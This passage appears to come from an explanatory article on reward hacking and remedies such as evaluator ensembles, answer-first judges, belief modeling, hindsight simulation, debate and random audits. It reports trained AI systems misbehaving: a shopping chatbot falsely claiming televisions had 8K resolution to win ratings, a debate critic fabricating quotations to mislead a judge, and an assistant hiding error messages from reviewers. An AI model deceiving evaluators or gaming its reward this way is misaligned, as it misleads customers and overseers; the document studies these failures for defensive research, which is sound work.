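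Ensembles worked better when their members differed in pretraining and not only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models is expensive. Even then, the members of an ensemble had errors in common. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote ones that were too short, policies trained for good summaries wrote ones that were too long, and chat assistants overused stock formats.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for language models that evaluate answers to school mathematics problems. Combining several evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training while the reward kept rising.

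Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much averaging can help. If J models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the ensemble's error = variance of one model's error × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

Averaging more models can reduce their separate mistakes but not the ones they share, which the policy can still exploit. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%.

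The models' scores can't reveal an error that all the models share. If every model gives an essay 8 points, the essay may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and every model has overrated it. The scores are identical in both cases, so finding the error requires outside information. For an ensemble fitted to one reviewer's verdicts, the shared error includes that reviewer's consistent mistakes.

### A judge that answers first

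One source of outside information is the judge's own attempt at the task. In the school mathematics experiments described earlier, Zhou's judges saw a solution and classified it as right or wrong. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when instructed to recompute the answer and reject the solution if uncertain.

Zhou then made the same judge write its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's. The judge still had access to the policy's solution but could accept it only if the two answers matched. Its false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012.

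A short argument shows why this can work. Suppose the judge reaches its answer independently and accepts only an exact match. If the policy's answer is wrong, the judge can accept it only by giving the same wrong answer. Therefore,

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

Accuracy here means the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge solved about 93% of problems, which puts the limit at about 7%. The measured rate was even lower because the judge and the policy rarely made the same mistake. The recomputing judge's rate was far above the limit, so its answers must have depended on the solutions it was shown.

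Hiding the policy's solution until the judge has given its own answer is the surest way to keep that answer independent. When Zhou did this on 1,319 test problems, the judge accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones. Zhou also used these verdicts as the reward in three training runs, and the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the checks before and after training. The method prevented the exploit but hardly changed the policy's accuracy at mathematics.

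The judge has to be able to solve the problems. Zhou tested this by having judges choose among 16 programs per problem and comparing how often they accepted the program they chose with how often it passed hidden tests. Committing to its own solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. But the gap grew from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

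The method also needs answers that a program can compare. Correct numerical answers match exactly, but two correct programs may differ on every line, and two good essays will not match. Once the judge has to decide whether different answers are equally good, the proof no longer applies and a persuasive answer can influence the judge again. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to grading criteria or runnable tests in advance, but leaves this to future work.

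A judge that must solve every problem again takes a lot of compute and rejects any correct answer it can't find itself, so it is a poor guide for a policy that has become better than the judge. It also stops being a simulated reviewer, because it no longer predicts what any reviewer would say.

### Modeling what the reviewer believed

Another approach keeps the reviewer's verdict but interprets it in light of what the reviewer believed. The robot hand described earlier seemed to grasp an object because it was between the object and the camera. A reward model would learn that people like a hand in that position. If developers knew the reviewer believed the hand had grasped the object, they could conclude that people like grasping and reward that instead.

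Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this idea into a theory. They describe an output by its features and assume that

reviewer's score = sum over features of (believed amount × value to the reviewer)

true score = sum over features of (actual amount × value to the reviewer)

One of their examples involves code with a security vulnerability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the reviewer gives 2 points to a working program without noticing its vulnerability, and −3 to another working program whose vulnerability is obvious. If developers know what the reviewer noticed in each case, they can infer that working code is worth 2 points and a vulnerability −5, so the first program's true score is 2 − 5 = −3.

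An ordinary reward model would treat the 2 points as correct and learn that the hidden vulnerability did no harm. The belief model corrects the reviewer's mistake using the reviewer's own values.

This works only if the reviewer sometimes notices each kind of problem. If the reviewer never noticed a vulnerability, their scores would be the same whether they hated vulnerabilities or liked them. Lang and Forré prove that the true scores can be recovered if the actual features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the features the reviewer believed were present in the outputs they judged.

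Nobody can list all the features a person cares about, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a very capable model:

1. Adapt a copy of the model so that it represents what the reviewer saw as the reviewer would understand it.
2. Fit a linear probe that predicts the reviewer's scores from those representations.
3. Apply the same probe to the original model's representations of the full output.

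For the first step, they suggest a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a prompt that changes the model's answers may not change its internal representations in the same way. If the copy notices a flaw that the reviewer missed, the probe will again learn that the flaw is harmless.

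A simpler version applies when the reviewer's only disadvantage is missing information. In the earlier example of the AI assistant that hides error messages, developers could fit the reward model to the logs as the reviewer saw them, then give it complete logs when it scores the policy. If errors were hidden from the reviewer, the reward model would be trained on a log that looks clean, so a good score for that log would teach it nothing about the hidden errors. It could still learn that errors are bad from logs where the reviewer saw them.

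Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical, so it has no measured results to compare with those of the other remedies. The cost is also unknown, though the proposal requires access to a capable model's internal activity.

### A verdict after the outcome is known

Letting the reviewer find out what happened is sometimes easier than working out what they believed. A customer may be pleased with a chatbot's advice on which television to buy, then discover that the television lacks the feature they wanted. A rating the customer gives after this discovery contains information that an earlier rating couldn't.

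Real outcomes can take a long time to appear, and bad advice may harm people in the meantime. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, therefore simulates the outcome. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something. A language model then simulates what the customer finds out afterwards, and an evaluator rates the chatbot only after that.

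Even an imperfect simulation can remove the incentive to mislead. With ordinary ratings, the chatbot can raise its score by making the evaluator expect a better outcome than the customer will get. If the simulated outcome depends on the product and not on what the chatbot said about it, a false claim can still persuade the customer to buy, but it can't improve the outcome.

Liang and colleagues tested this in invented shops. The chatbot could see a table of three products with their features and prices, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a product with the feature, utility was the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1.

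Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, acted as both evaluator and simulator during training. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, its satisfaction ratings rose while the customer's actual utility fell. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution although neither did. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none of the options had it.

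Two hundred people then used the chatbots, half with each version. The participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers chose whether to keep it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
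| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People initially rated the two chatbots almost the same, but the first chatbot's customers would have been better off, on average, buying nothing. This is unusually direct evidence that an exploit learned from a model's ratings can work on people, and that a later verdict can expose it.

However, the shops were a favorable setting because each customer had one stated requirement and a table contained the correct answer. For medical advice or a company's strategy, the simulator would have to predict a long chain of events, and the policy might learn to give advice whose consequences the simulator predicts wrongly. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations would need a more adaptable simulation. The method also adds a simulated decision and outcome to every training example.

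### A critic before the verdict

When nobody can wait for an outcome, another model can look for mistakes before the judge decides, a method called debate. Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model to play both a solver, which answered a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker judge read both and voted eight times. If six votes favored the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

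Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

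In early experiments, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Limiting criticisms to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

The critic was told to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for defeating the solver and eventually almost never conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it judged, the critic made up quotations from the solver's answer. Letting the solver reply to the criticism helped the weakened judge but not the ordinary one.

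Debate training also took more steps, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic. It doesn't always reduce exploitation. Kenton and colleagues describe a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate improved the solver's accuracy while the critic increasingly misled the judge with false criticisms. They note that this study used easier problems, most of which the model could already solve before training.

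In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. They did not train any of the models. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged the answers. For comparison, the judge also heard only the stronger model's defense of its answer.

The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models, lowering the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points while the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. This is useful for training because accepting a wrong answer teaches the policy a mistake, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

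In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work much less often once a critic had joined, and treated the criticism as evidence in itself. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. This rule is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs.

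One criticism provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The method therefore needs only one extra model response per answer, though the judge has a longer text to read.

Both studies used language models as judges, on tasks with known answers. To apply the method to a simulated reviewer, developers would need verdicts that the real reviewer gave after reading criticisms, because a model fitted to the reviewer's unaided verdicts has learned what they say when nobody points out the mistake.

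### Random audits

All these remedies can fail without any visible drop in predicted approval, so developers need a separate way to measure errors. They can audit every suspicious output and a known fraction of the rest, chosen at random. This is better than reviewing only suspicious outputs, which misses exploits that look ordinary, or only a small random sample, which may miss rare ones.

Suppose a simulated reviewer approves 10,000 outputs and an automatic check flags 400 of them, perhaps because several reward models disagree about them. The auditor reviews all 400, along with a random 5% of the other 9,600:

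| | Approved outputs | Audited | Found wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 9,600 | 480 | 12 | 20 | 240 |
| Total | 10,000 | 880 | 132 | | 360 |

Each unflagged output had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each one in the audit stands for 20. In general,

estimated number wrong = sum over wrong outputs found of (1 / chance of selection)

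The estimate is 360 wrong approvals, or 3.6%. Without the weights, the developer would get 132 out of 880, or 15%, because the audit deliberately includes so many suspicious outputs. Counting only the flagged mistakes would give 1.2% and miss two thirds of the wrong approvals.

The estimate is still rough because the random part contained only 12 mistakes. The true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 230 to 490. Even if the random part had contained no mistakes, there could still be around 60 among the unflagged outputs. At ten minutes per output, the 880 reviews would take about 147 hours, compared with almost 1,700 for all 10,000. Estimating the false-positive rate would also require auditing rejected outputs.

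The random part is essential because an automatic check can miss the errors that training exploits. Disagreement between reward models can't reveal a mistake they all make. Afrin and Shihab also cite a study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples for training reward models by disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

Audits can also discourage bad behavior if their results affect the reward. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, borrow a condition from the economics of crime:

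chance of an audit × (reward for passing − reward when caught) > gain from misbehaving

If passing earns a reward of 1, getting caught earns −1, and misbehaving adds 0.3 either way, an audit rate above 15% is enough to remove the incentive to misbehave. Changing the penalty to −5 lowers that threshold to 5%. Both figures assume that an audit always catches misbehavior.

If the auditor is also trained on rewards, it learns to stop auditing once a harsh penalty has made the policy behave well, because most audits then find nothing but still take effort. The policy can then misbehave again. Agarwal and colleagues respond by adjusting both models' rewards during training. A developer can avoid this problem by fixing the random audit rate in advance, but then has to keep running audits that find nothing.

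They tested their method on a model that could either write a program or decline, while a second model tried to write a test the program would fail. The share of problems on which the first model submitted a wrong program fell from 62% to 29%, but stayed around 60% with fixed rewards. On a new set of problems, though, the model declined so often that it solved fewer of them than a model trained with a simple fixed reward. Each method had only one training run.

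In that experiment, running the programs against existing tests showed whether they were correct. Most audits record only the auditor's verdict, so if the auditor is the reviewer whom the model simulates, the audit will miss that reviewer's own mistakes. A more careful auditor will catch some of them. Suppose the auditor in the example never rejects a correct output but overlooks 40% of incorrect ones at random. The 360 estimated mistakes would then correspond to about 600 real ones. If a policy has learned to produce mistakes that this auditor overlooks, the real number could be much higher, and no weighting of the auditor's verdicts would reveal it.

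Afrin and Shihab show that a second auditor can help when audit scores are noisy. Developers subtract each auditor's score from the simulated reviewer's score, then calculate the covariance of the two differences across outputs. If the auditors' mistakes are independent of each other and of the simulated reviewer's, they cancel out on average, and the covariance measures how much the simulated reviewer's own errors vary. But two people with the same training and ten minutes per output may well overlook the same things. Pairing a person with a program that runs the code, or with a record of what happened after somebody used the output, would make the mistakes more independent.
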